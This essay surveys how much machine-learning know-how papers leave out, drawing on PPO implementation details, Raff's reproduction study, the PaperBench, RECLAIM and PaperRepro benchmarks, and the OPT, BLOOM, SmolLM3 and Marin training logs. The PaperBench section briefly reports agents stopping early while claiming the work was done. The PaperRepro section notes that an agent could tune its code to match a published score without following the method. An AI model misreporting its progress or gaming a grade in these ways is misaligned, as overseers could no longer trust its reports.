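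The authors also describe how to tell whether an implementation is broken. At the first step of the first update, every ratio of new to old action probabilities should be exactly 1; otherwise the program has stored or recomputed the old probabilities wrongly. The measure of how far the policy moves in an update usually stays below 0.02, and a much higher value usually means a bug. A correct implementation should score about 400 on Breakout, which many of the implementations they found online did not. These checks cover much of what an experienced researcher looks for in a training run, and they can be written down in a few paragraphs.

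Some readers first learned of Huang's list through personal contact. Bales writes in *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022) that he came across it at a talk by Huang, who worked at the same company. The list reminded him of a branch of statistics that has its own tricks, including defaults that work strangely well for no clear reason.

### What four of the details do

Normalising the advantages means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Suppose three actions have advantages of 10, 12 and 14. Because all three are positive, training would raise the probability of every action, including the worst. After normalisation the advantages become −1, 0 and 1, so training raises the probability of the best action and lowers that of the worst. Normalising also keeps updates at a similar size whether a task gives rewards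 in ones or in thousands. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made little difference on their robots. OpenAI's code normalises within each minibatch, the small portion of the data used for a single weight update, but a table of PPO details in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists normalisation over the whole batch of collected data.

Orthogonal initialisation sets a layer's starting weights so that their rows are at right angles to one another, which helps signals pass through the network without growing or shrinking much. OpenAI's code also multiplies the weights by a factor that depends on the layer, and the factor for the last layer of the policy is only 0.01. With such small weights, the untrained policy chooses actions with almost the same probabilities in every situation, so training doesn't have to undo strong random preferences. Engstrom and colleagues found that orthogonal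 initialisation and scaling together improved performance. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested them separately and found that the small last layer helped, but that most ways of choosing the other weights worked equally well. The small last layer therefore probably accounts for most of the benefit that Engstrom and colleagues measured.

Annealing the learning rate means lowering it steadily, here from 0.0003 to zero over a robot's training run. Large steps help early on, when the policy is poor, but later they can wreck a policy that works. Engstrom and colleagues needed annealing to reach PPO's best scores. In the larger study it helped on four of the five robots, but the gains were very small except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the gain was 15%.

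Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running total of recent rewards. Without it, the value network might have to predict totals in the tens for one robot and in the thousands for another, so the same learning rate would not suit both. The code doesn't subtract the average, because if a robot earns one point for every moment it stays upright, subtracting the average would turn that steady reward into zero and the robot would no longer be rewarded for staying upright. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a related step, which rescales the value network's targets. It was crucial on two robots but clearly harmful on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found reward scaling useful. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that the results differ because they had switched off value clipping. If so, one detail's usefulness depends on whether another is present, and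 advice about either one alone could mislead.

### The same pattern with language models

Developers later used PPO to fine-tune language models on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they would prefer, and PPO uses that network's score as the reward. The language model is the policy, and each token it chooses is an action.

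In 2019, OpenAI released code with its first paper on using PPO to train language models from human feedback (RLHF). Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, picked out details of that code that people often overlook and rebuilt the program in current frameworks. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the results of OpenAI's 2020 work on training models to write summaries, using open models of several sizes, and describes the choices that made this possible.

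Written details are more useful for large language models than they were for the robots, because newcomers cannot easily work out by trial and error which details matter. Engstrom and colleagues could train 80 policies for one number in a table, but few groups could afford to do that with a large language model. Some of the explanations have since appeared in a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which has a table giving a reason for each detail. For example, it recommends tracking how far the policy moves because clipping doesn't always prevent destructive changes.

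### Code came before the explanation

OpenAI published the code containing these details at the same time as the paper, but it took about three years for other researchers to describe the main ones in prose, and nearly five for the full list to appear. Until then, the details were public only as code, which other libraries were copying. A language model pretrained on public code in 2019 could have learned value clipping and the small last layer from many examples, and could have reproduced them when a user asked for PPO, before any paper had explained them.

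A model that had learned only from the code files would copy value clipping along with the useful steps. Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that value clipping helped, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made their policies worse at every setting they tried.

A model may not apply these details unprompted even if its training data contained them. Asking it to write PPO is a weak test, because it may reproduce a popular single-file version with every detail in place. A better test would change the task so that a standard detail becomes a mistake. For example, the usual Atari setup turns every reward into +1, 0 or −1, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for many games. In a game where the agent has to prefer a large prize to a small one, that step hides the difference between them. A model that understood the detail would leave it out or at least warn the user, while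 one that had only learned the usual code would probably include it.

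## Rebuilding published results from the paper alone

Anyone who wanted to know how PPO worked could eventually read OpenAI's code, but a reader who has only the paper must guess whatever it leaves out. The rate at which such readers reproduce the results is therefore a rough measure of how much of the necessary know-how papers contain. For a long time the best evidence came from one researcher who tried to reproduce the results of hundreds of papers by himself. Researchers have since given the same task to AI agents, so they can vary how much help the agents get and measure the effect.

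### One researcher and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, that each proposed at least one new algorithm. Edward Raff spent years writing a library of machine-learning algorithms, and he based the study on his notes about the papers he tried to implement. He wrote the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose official code he had seen before he managed to reproduce it. He also excluded papers by friends, coworkers and his academic adviser, because he knew how they wrote and could question them more easily than a stranger could.

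He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For claims about large speed-ups he accepted the right order of magnitude, so 300 times faster was good enough if the paper reported 700. When a paper ranked several algorithms, at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to match. As a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By these standards he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The slowest took him four and a half years, on and off.

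Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones went along with success. Ten did. His counts give these success rates for some of them:

| Feature | Papers reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed one reading | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Needed two or three readings | 70 of 78 | 90% |
| Needed four or five readings | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| Needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Gave its hyperparameters | 138 of 192 | 72% |
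| Did not give them | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Mainly experimental | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 | 37% |
| Needed a computing cluster | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The number of readings predicts success best, but it partly measures Raff's own difficulties. He counted how often he had to read a paper before he believed he had implemented the whole algorithm, and people who are stuck tend to reread. The result for hyperparameters is more informative because anyone can check whether a paper lists them or explains how the authors chose them. Still, Raff failed on 54 papers that did this and succeeded on 21 that did not.

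Raff had more trouble reproducing papers with terse pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm partway between prose and code, than papers with none. He reproduced 14 of the 17 papers whose pseudocode was almost as detailed as real code and 58 of the 79 that had no pseudocode, but only 23 of the 57 that gave a terse list of steps. He thinks that authors who omit pseudocode often explain the method well in some other way, while a terse list makes the reader go back and forth through the paper for details. Papers with more equations per page were also harder to reproduce.

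The ten papers that needed a computing cluster are the most relevant to large language models, which also need clusters. Raff had access to a cluster and still reproduced none of the ten. He suspects the papers left out how the machines were organised, including how they were connected and how jobs were scheduled, but says he can't confirm this. Ten papers are also too few to show much.

Raff did not record why each attempt failed, and says he should have, but he rarely suspected that a result was false. From memory, he lists as causes ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients that authors expected the reader to derive, and "minor" details, such as a hyperparameter, that turned out to matter a lot. An author could have fixed any of these problems by writing more, which puts them in Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge.

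### What changed when authors replied

For 50 papers, Raff emailed the authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors did not (4%). This difference in success rate is larger than for almost any other feature he recorded.

This resembles the laser study, in which no laboratory succeeded without personal contact. But Raff reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers, or 68%, without any correspondence. He often wrote to authors because something in their paper was missing or unclear, so the 50 papers he wrote about were probably harder than average. He reproduced only 46% of them. Contact was unnecessary for most papers but seems to have been nearly essential for a difficult minority.

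*Position* (2026), which argues for making papers easier to verify, describes Raff's result as reproducibility rising to 85% when the authors help. This reading is too strong, because authors did not reply at random, and those who answer a stranger's email may also write more careful papers. Raff adds that a reply may have motivated him to keep going, as the visits from Moscow did for the physicists in Glasgow. Still, motivation and careful writing alone can't easily explain the difference between 85% and 4%. The most likely explanation is that the authors knew things the papers left out. They explained these things by email, so the knowledge could be put in writing, and a language model could have learned it if anyone had published the emails.

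The study covers 255 papers but only one reader, Raff. Many of the papers describe common algorithms that he wanted for his library. Other people had already reproduced these, and he could consult lecture notes on them, which probably raised his success rate. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six Bayesian papers and none of the four on fairness. He advises against reading much into this, since he is not an expert in every topic. A Bayesian statistician might have had the opposite experience. Whether a paper contains enough information depends partly on how much the reader already knows, and one person's results are not enough to separate the effect of the paper from the effect of the reader's knowledge.

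Raff's 63.5% success rate counts a paper he reproduced in an afternoon the same as the one that took him four and a half years. He suggested borrowing survival analysis from medicine and treating a paper as "surviving" until someone reproduces it. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) does this, measuring how long each implementation took. Time is probably a better measure of missing know-how than the success rate, because a persistent reader can often make up for a missing detail with a few weeks of trial and error.

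### Checklists and code release

By the time of Raff's study, conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, had made reproducibility part of reviewing or adopted policies encouraging authors to share code. Raff's data suggest that encouraging code release will not by itself improve the papers. He reproduced 68% of the papers whose authors had released code and 59% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because he never looked at the code, this result shows only that authors who release code do not write noticeably more complete papers, and the code may still help readers.

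According to *Position*, the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research has gone further by introducing reproducibility checklists, structured abstracts, badges for papers that make their data or code available, and published reports by people who have tried to reproduce a paper. A checklist works well for know-how that authors have but forget to mention. If it has an item for hyperparameters, they will probably report them, and Raff's figures suggest that this helps. But a checklist can't include a setting that no one realises is important, such as the small last layer in PPO's code. The reports can help with such settings, because a person who has failed and then succeeded knows what was missing.

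Most authors at a leading conference now release their code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had an agent check which artifacts were available for a sample of 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers it could fully verify, 33% had code, data and trained weights, and another 44% had code and data but no weights. Only 13% had usable data but no code. The rest had no experiments or relied on material that outsiders couldn't get. A reader in 2026 therefore depends less on the text of a paper than Raff did. But even a code repository usually leaves out most of the versions that didn't work.

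### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can rebuild papers from scratch. It uses 20 papers that had received prominent places at ICML 2024, another leading conference. An agent receives the paper and must write all the code for its experiments and a script to run them. It may browse the internet but may not open the original code or anyone else's replication. The researchers searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden pages and disqualified ten of them. They then ran each agent's script on a fresh machine, so that an agent could not just type in the expected results.

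Grading a single attempt takes a person tens of hours, so the team worked with an author of each paper to break the replication into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements, 8,316 in all. Each requirement at the bottom is either met or not, and each one above it gets the weighted average of the scores below. Suppose a paper has two main results, one with twice the weight of the other. An agent that meets three of the four equally weighted requirements for the heavier result and none for the lighter one scores (2 × 75% + 1 × 0%) / 3 = 50%. A language model does the grading. When tested against human graders, it had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing scored 0.49.

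PaperBench also gives agents an addendum of clarifications from the papers' authors. This makes the benchmark fairer, since an agent cannot guess what only the authors know. But it also removes some of the difficulty that Raff faced when nobody answered his emails. PaperBench mostly tests whether an agent can complete a long engineering task after the authors have filled in the worst gaps in the paper.

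The first scores are now only of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on average, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Most of the models tended to stop early, with a message that the work was done or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. When the team prevented o1 from stopping early and prompted it to work piece by piece, its score rose to 24.4%.

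Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, each choosing papers they felt confident about. On the three papers for which a full comparison was possible, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it hardly improved after that. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading, and passed it after about 24 hours. They could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so their score includes some help from models. It is also higher than an average researcher's would be, because they chose papers that suited them and only the best of three attempts counted.

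Later models have done better, but their published results are hard to compare with the first ones. For its safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model several generations newer than o1, OpenAI used only the ten of the 20 papers that need little outside data, and the model could not browse. OpenAI called the result "a new upper bound among our models" but gave the scores only in a chart. The human score of 41.4% comes from a different set of papers, so it is not a fair standard for this result.

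Another team ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a cheaper version of the benchmark in which the grader reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Starace and colleagues had tested that model as a grader and found an F1 of only 0.59, not far above guessing. They had also found that o1's scores on the cheaper version were only weakly related to its scores on the full one. Neither study is a good basis for judging how close agents now are to human researchers on this task.

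Another problem is that the papers date from 2024 and the original code for nearly all of them is online, so a recent model may have seen it in pretraining. Starace and colleagues thought this unlikely for the models they tested but warned that it could affect later ones. A high score by a 2026 model could therefore reflect engineering skill or memorized code.

### The same task with and without the authors' code

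Salunkhe and colleagues built the RECLAIM benchmark from recent papers in their NeurIPS sample, and they can rebuild it every year from new ones. For each of 100 papers, they chose one published result to reproduce and set a tolerance and a limit on computing time. The agent gets the paper and everything its authors released. A language model then grades the attempt from the logs, tracing each number to the run that produced it and giving zero for a number copied from the paper.

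Four models each tried once to reproduce each paper. The best model for each type of paper reproduced 41% of those that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. The groups contain different papers, so missing code cannot explain the whole gap between 41% and 15%. Authors who do not release code may also work on harder problems or describe their work less well. Still, the order is what one would expect if the code contains know-how that the text lacks.

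The 41% is more surprising, because the researchers had checked that the agents had everything they needed to reproduce those papers. At least some of the failures without code must therefore have causes other than missing information. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their available computing time. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results probably underestimate what agents could do in 2026.

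Agents do much better when they only have to run code known to work. On CORE-Bench, an older benchmark of that kind, recent models have nearly reached the maximum score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a follow-up in which researchers attempted 20 papers both by hand and with an agent, and recorded where the agent failed and a person had to step in. Agents can also do this work without remembering the paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents given anonymised code and data rarely identified the paper they came from.

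### PaperRepro's definition of tacit knowledge

PaperRepro is a system of agents that tries to recover the missing details using other papers. In *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), its designers, Li, Wang and colleagues, formally define Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge so that their claims can be checked.

Rebuilding a paper requires many decisions, such as how to clean the data, which learning rate to use and when to stop training. Whether an agent can get a decision right depends on what it has to work with. Li and colleagues define four sets of resources, each of which contains the one before:

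- R0 is the text of the paper.
- R1 adds the papers it cites and their code.
- R2 adds what the agent sees when it runs its own attempt, such as error messages, training logs and scores.
- R3 adds a wider group of papers with similar implementations, their code, and the results of running it.

They define the tacit knowledge in a paper as every decision the agent cannot get right with R0 but can get right with R3. It is relational if R1 is enough, somatic if the agent needs R2, and collective if it needs R3. Suppose a paper on recommending films describes its network only as "following earlier work". If the agent can find the number of layers in the earlier work's code, the number is relational. If the agent can discover that the learning rate is too high only by watching training fail, the rate is somatic. If everyone in the field drops viewers who have rated fewer than five films but no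 single paper makes this clear, the convention is collective, because the agent has to compare many implementations to notice it.

The definition is clear enough to build a system around, but it is narrower than the ordinary meaning of tacit knowledge. It excludes any decision that the agent cannot get right even with R3. That leaves out anything that was never made public and that running the code doesn't reveal, such as why a team gave up on an obvious alternative. All tacit knowledge is therefore recoverable by definition, and a system that recovered all of it could still lack much of what the researchers knew.

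Whether a detail counts as tacit also depends on the agent. Details missing from the PPO paper are tacit for a model trained only on papers, but not for one that saw PPO's code many times in pretraining and can fill them in when given only the paper.

Two of the labels also have different meanings here than they did for Collins. Li and colleagues use "somatic" for what an agent learns by running code and reading the output, which involves no trained body. Collins doubted that anybody could soon make collective knowledge explicit, but in PaperRepro collective knowledge is a list of common practices that the system writes down as notes. By Collins's standards, most of it would count as relational knowledge that nobody had yet collected.

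### Recovering the missing details

PaperRepro first has five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code by how relevant their implementations are. It keeps the papers that rank high and on which the reviewers agree, then takes three steps, one for each kind of knowledge.

To recover relational knowledge, the agent compares the target paper with each cited paper it has kept. It marks each component of the cited code as reusable, in need of changes, or irrelevant, writes the parts that the cited code doesn't cover from scratch, and assembles a first version. In two of the three fields that Li and colleagues tested, more than 70% of the first version was copied or adapted from the cited papers' code, so much of what a paper omits is already public in the code of the papers it cites.

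To recover somatic knowledge, the agent runs this version, reads the errors, logs and scores, then edits the code and runs it again. It stops when the result is close enough to the published one or when it runs out of attempts.

To prepare for the collective step, the system sorts the papers for each task into clusters with similar implementations. It then reproduces 191 training papers in three rounds and looks for patterns that recur within a cluster. It keeps a pattern as a note if the pattern appears often enough and improves results on another 30 papers. The early notes are simple rules, such as keeping all the data on the same device. Later ones include training tricks and, by the third round, more general advice about simplifying a network's design. For each new paper, the agent receives the notes from the three closest clusters and revises its code again.

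The system makes these notes from its own attempts, presumably including the unsuccessful ones, so they replace part of the record of failures that authors didn't publish. This is expensive, but an agent can do it without visiting a laboratory. The notes also helped models other than the one that made them, and notes made by a smaller model helped larger ones.

### Measuring the gap

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers released after 2025, so that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, was unlikely to have seen them. The papers cover ten tasks in recommendation, time series and graph learning, which deals with data about networks of connected items. For each score, they take the difference between the official code's result and the rebuilt code's result, and divide it by the larger of the two:

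gap = |official − rebuilt| / max(official, rebuilt)

If the official code reaches an accuracy of 0.80 and the rebuilt code 0.72, the gap is 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. If the rebuilt code reaches 0.88, it is better than the original, but the gap is still 0.08 / 0.88 = 9.1%. Code that doesn't run gets a score of 0, so its gap is 100%.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, against about 34.7% for its strongest rival, AutoReproduce, which also uses code from cited papers. The reported improvement of 24.68% is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, PaperRepro's gap was about 71% smaller. It was below 10% on seven of the ten tasks, but 25.44% on detecting anomalies in time series and 20.17% on recommendations that use images and text. Experts who compared the systems' code with the papers gave PaperRepro an average of 8.49 out of 10, against 6.23 for AutoReproduce.

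Whether 10% is close depends on the claim. If a paper reports that its method beats the previous best by 3%, a rebuilt version that falls 10% short cannot confirm it. RECLAIM requires the agent to reach a particular result within a tolerance, so its low success rates don't directly contradict PaperRepro's small gap. The test conditions also differ. Salunkhe and colleagues gave the agents a deliberately plain setup, while PaperRepro had 191 related papers to practise on.

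### What each step contributes

Li and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and measured the average gap again:

| Version | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without reusing cited code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without notes from related papers | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without choosing which cited papers to use | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without running and revising the code | 49.55% | 52.33% |

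Running the code mattered most. Without it, the gap on recommendation tasks rose by almost 39 points, compared with 11 points without the reuse of cited code. That fits the argument that an agent that can experiment can make up for much of what papers leave out.

These figures aren't shares of the missing knowledge, though. On recommendation tasks, the four increases total about 109 points, but the gap could rise by at most 89 before reaching 100%, so the parts must overlap or depend on one another. For example, the choice of cited papers affects both the first version of the code and the notes the agent receives.

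The penalty for code that doesn't run also makes the largest figure hard to interpret. Suppose that without the revision step about 43% of the programs crashed, and the rest were as accurate as with it. The average gap would then be about 50%, as in the table, but the step would mainly be fixing ordinary bugs that any competent programmer can fix, such as arrays whose sizes don't match. Knowing how a healthy training run should look is a different skill, and the average doesn't show how much of it the agent acquired. Reporting crashes separately would have helped.

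The result for choosing papers also raises a problem for the definition. Li and colleagues assume that extra resources never make an agent worse at a decision, but the system's gap seems to quadruple when it skips the selection and works with a larger, less relevant set of cited papers. A real agent therefore needs to recognise which code is relevant, as well as have access to it. People learn this skill too, and a supervisor passes some of it on when she tells a student which of the thirty cited papers to read.

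### The published result as a guide

PaperRepro's revision step also relies on a published score, which a researcher with a new idea doesn't have. After each run, the agent compares its score with the one in the paper. If the paper reports 0.80 and the agent gets 0.65, the gap indicates that something is wrong, and the agent keeps looking. With a new idea, a score of 0.65 could be due to a bug, a badly chosen learning rate or the limits of the idea itself.

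People who reproduce papers also know the published results, so it is reasonable to give them to an agent in a test of reproduction. Raff had them for all 255 papers, and he suspected that tables helped him more than graphs because they gave him an exact number to aim for. But original research has no published result to aim for, so success at rebuilding papers is weaker evidence about original research than the similarity of the work suggests.

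The comparison may also slightly overstate how well PaperRepro reproduces papers. The system tries to reduce nearly the same gap that Li and colleagues use to grade it, so an agent could adjust its settings until the score matched, even if its method differed from the paper's. The experts' high ratings make this less worrying, because the experts judged whether the code followed the paper. A stricter test would hide the published scores from the agent until it had declared its code finished, so it would have to decide for itself when a training run had gone well.

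## What training logs record: OPT-175B and later open projects

A researcher training a new model has no published score to compare with her own, so she has to judge from the run itself whether it is going well. A few teams have shown outsiders how they made such judgements by publishing their training logs, dated records of what happened during a run and what the team changed. The best known is the 114-page logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained in late 2021 to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta released the logbook with the model in May 2022, and *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, its paper on the model, promised the release of all its development notes.

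### Two months with 992 GPUs

The team had very little room for research. *Scaling Up LLM Pretraining*, a university lecture (Ippolito and Xiong, 2024), lists the team's constraints in November 2021. It had 1,024 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic in training, and a deadline at the end of the year. The run would take at least 33 days even if nothing went wrong, and nobody on the team had trained a model at this scale. The team had hoped to use improvements it had found on small models, but many did not work on larger ones, and it settled for "nothing too fancy". Susan Zhang, one of the project's leaders, says such work looks "rather haphazard" because no one has enough computing time to test every choice (talk abstract reproduced in Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*).

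Engineers took turns on call and wrote up what they saw and did. Many entries are about broken machines. During training the GPUs work in step, so a single faulty one can stop them all. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months and the replacement of more than 100 machines. It estimates that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. For each manual restart, the team paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the bad machines and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based on the logbook, quotes entries such as "Node failure at ~1950 steps" and a warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of independent notes on the run, the GPUs were doing useful work only 52% to 59% of the time.

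Keeping a training run going through interruptions is easy to describe in writing, and software now does much of it. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, on about 16,000 GPUs, had more than 400 interruptions in 54 days, and the system recovered from nearly all of them automatically. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches checkpointing and automatic restarts to supercomputer users who have never trained a language model.

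The logbook also covers mistakes that papers rarely mention. Some early tuning runs were useless because of a bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several GPUs. The team also abandoned one full-scale attempt, run 11, after watching its loss, and continued with run 12. The team plotted every run automatically, but according to the course notes, a curve doesn't show why somebody changed a setting. The written entries are there to record those reasons.

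### A diverging loss, step by step

The hardest problem was that the loss sometimes shot up and did not come back down. To follow what the engineers did, it helps to know how they stored numbers. They kept the weights in a 16-bit format called FP16, in which very small gradients round to zero. To avoid this, the program multiplies the loss by a scaling factor before computing the gradients, and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If the factor is too large, some gradients exceed 65,504, the largest number FP16 can hold. The program then skips that step and halves the factor. After many steps without overflow, it raises the factor again.

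In a healthy run the factor therefore goes up and down, but in a failing run the gradients keep overflowing, so the program keeps halving the factor. Sixteen halvings take it from 64 to about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor had also crashed towards zero and the activations (the numbers the network passes between its layers) had spiked in the last layer.

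They used this to decide how far back to restart. A run may already be failing at the last checkpoint before the loss rises, so they looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. They restarted from there with a lower learning rate, and the run recovered. They also found that capping the size of the gradient at 0.3 instead of 1.0 helped early in training.

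Other changes worked less well. They replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a simpler algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor let the run recover from some divergences but not others. A newer version of the library they were using slowed the growth of the activations.

The debugging instinct in this case consisted of knowing which two numbers to check besides the loss, and distrusting the latest checkpoint. Both can be explained in a paragraph, and Zhang and colleagues included them in the paper. But they had only one run and could not compare different fixes, so nobody knows whether a smaller cut in the learning rate would have been enough.

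The paper gives less information about why the team chose its settings. It says that all the models use the ReLU activation function. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, one reader's notes on the project, adds that the team could not get an alternative, swish, to work well with 16-bit numbers. Someone who has only the paper would learn that ReLU works but not that swish had failed, and might spend a week finding that out.

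### BLOOM's failed rehearsal

The BigScience collaboration of several hundred researchers trained BLOOM, a model of almost the same size (176 billion weights), on a French public supercomputer. Training started on 11 March 2022 (BigScience, 2022). Meta published its log after its run was over, but BigScience worked in the open. For its training runs, it posted "chronicles" of experiments and a summary of lessons learned. For an early 13-billion-weight run, it also copied the log file to a public site every hour and gave instructions for following it.

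The most useful part of the record describes a model that failed. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, written to share the "hidden knowledge" of how to train such models, describes several months spent on a model of about 100 billion weights whose loss kept diverging. The team blamed the FP16 number format and trained BLOOM in another 16-bit format, BF16. FP16 uses 5 bits for the size of a number and 10 for its precision, while BF16 uses 8 and 7. BF16 is less precise but can hold numbers up to about 10 to the power of 38, so gradients hardly ever overflow and no scaling factor is needed. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024), the collaboration's 74-page paper, covers this episode in a few sentences and presents the explanation as a hypothesis. That caution is sensible because the team had also moved to newer GPUs and added a normalisation step at the start of the network.

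Two teams ran into the same trouble with FP16 independently, so their logs together are much stronger evidence against it than either log alone. The logs also show how quickly such know-how goes out of date. GPUs only began to support BF16 around 2021, and once most teams had switched to it, few needed to know how to read a scaling factor. A language model that had learned the OPT logbook thoroughly might recommend a fix for a problem that newer runs no longer have.

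### The Smol Training Playbook

Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, in July 2025. The release post, *SmolLM3* (2025), gave more detail than most papers do, including about the data and the training framework. Three months later, Hugging Face published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a book-length account of how the team developed the model. In the introduction, the team complains that published reports "only show what worked". Tunstall, a co-author of the playbook, goes further in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

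One such decision was about embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the start of the network and numbers back into token probabilities at the end. A model can use one shared table for both jobs or two separate ones, and in a small model the tables account for a large share of the weights. The team compared a 1.2-billion-weight test model that shared its table with the same network using separate tables, which had 1.46 billion weights. The two did about equally well on nearly all the benchmarks. The team then trained a third model with separate tables but only 25 layers instead of 32, to bring it back to 1.2 billion weights, and it did worse than both. So they shared the table and used the saved weights for more layers. A paper would normally report this choice only as "tied embeddings", and a reader would not know how much it mattered or what the team had compared it with.

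The playbook also describes a bug in the real run. Early on, the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. The team eventually found that the tensor-parallelism code gave every GPU in a group the same random seed, so parts of the network that should have started out different were identical. They fixed the seeds and restarted. The bug was very hard to spot because the run didn't crash and the loss fell normally. The team noticed it only because they had an earlier model and knew to compare the new one with it.

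Meta's team had also lost runs to a tensor-parallelism bug, and its logbook had been public for three years by then. Reading about a mistake evidently doesn't stop people from making a similar one in different code. But a reader of both documents would now know to test the tensor-parallelism code first, and a language model trained on them might learn to do the same.

Third, the team disclosed that it ran more than 100 ablations, experiments that change one design choice at a time, and that these used more than half as much GPU time as the main run. Ordinary papers usually report only the handful of ablations that support the final design.

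### Marin's work in public

Since then Marin, a project that began at Stanford, has made its record more complete than any of these. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs as well as its models. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link each experiment to a public discussion and a one-line verdict. Some verdicts are firm, such as "Llama3 tokenizer is the best", but the team decided to use one extra loss term because it "seems not harmful". People make many such choices for similar reasons, which few journals would print.

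The logs of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model show how uncertain debugging instincts can be. For the first 70,000 steps, the loss spiked far more often than it had with the team's smaller model. When the team asked people outside the project, some said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team carried on because the loss recovered quickly each time and the model was well ahead of the team's other test models for the same amount of computing.

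According to Marin's report on the loss spikes, the team also tried capping the gradients more tightly, skipping steps with unusual losses or gradients, and limiting the size of each weight update, but nothing made much difference. They noticed that an unusually large update came before every spike, which suggested that the spikes had a cause in the network and were not just a response to odd batches of text.

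Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the spikes became persistent around step 70,000, and that the team eventually changed the network itself in the middle of training. Attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on the others, multiplies two lists of numbers called queries and keys. If these grow large, their product can grow out of control. The team copied the existing weights into a version of the network that first rescales the queries and keys, and the spikes stopped after a short adjustment. Other open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, already used this step, so the fix was public knowledge, but it had been difficult to recognise that it applied to this problem.

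The same retrospective includes details that a paper would probably leave out. The team reduced the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 because they had three groups of processors and 8,192 doesn't divide evenly by three. They changed it back when they moved to other hardware. Someone who saw only the settings might assume that 7,680 was chosen for a theoretical reason.

In 2026 the Marin team also started to write down its expectations. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) relays a post by Percy Liang, a member of the team, about a model with 129 billion weights. Before the run, the team published a forecast that the loss would end at 2.252, and it ended lower. The OPT team could not rely on its small experiments as much. A public forecast is also valuable because hindsight cannot influence it, whereas Marin admits that it wrote its account of its first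 8-billion-weight model after the run and that the account may contain small errors.

Another way to be open is to release a model's weights from many points during training, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does with OLMo, so that others can investigate later. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* uses these saved weights to look for what might have made one run unstable. It suggests two possible causes, shrinking embeddings and extreme values appearing in the early layers, which researchers can find in the weights even if nobody noticed them during training.

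### Instructions for beginners

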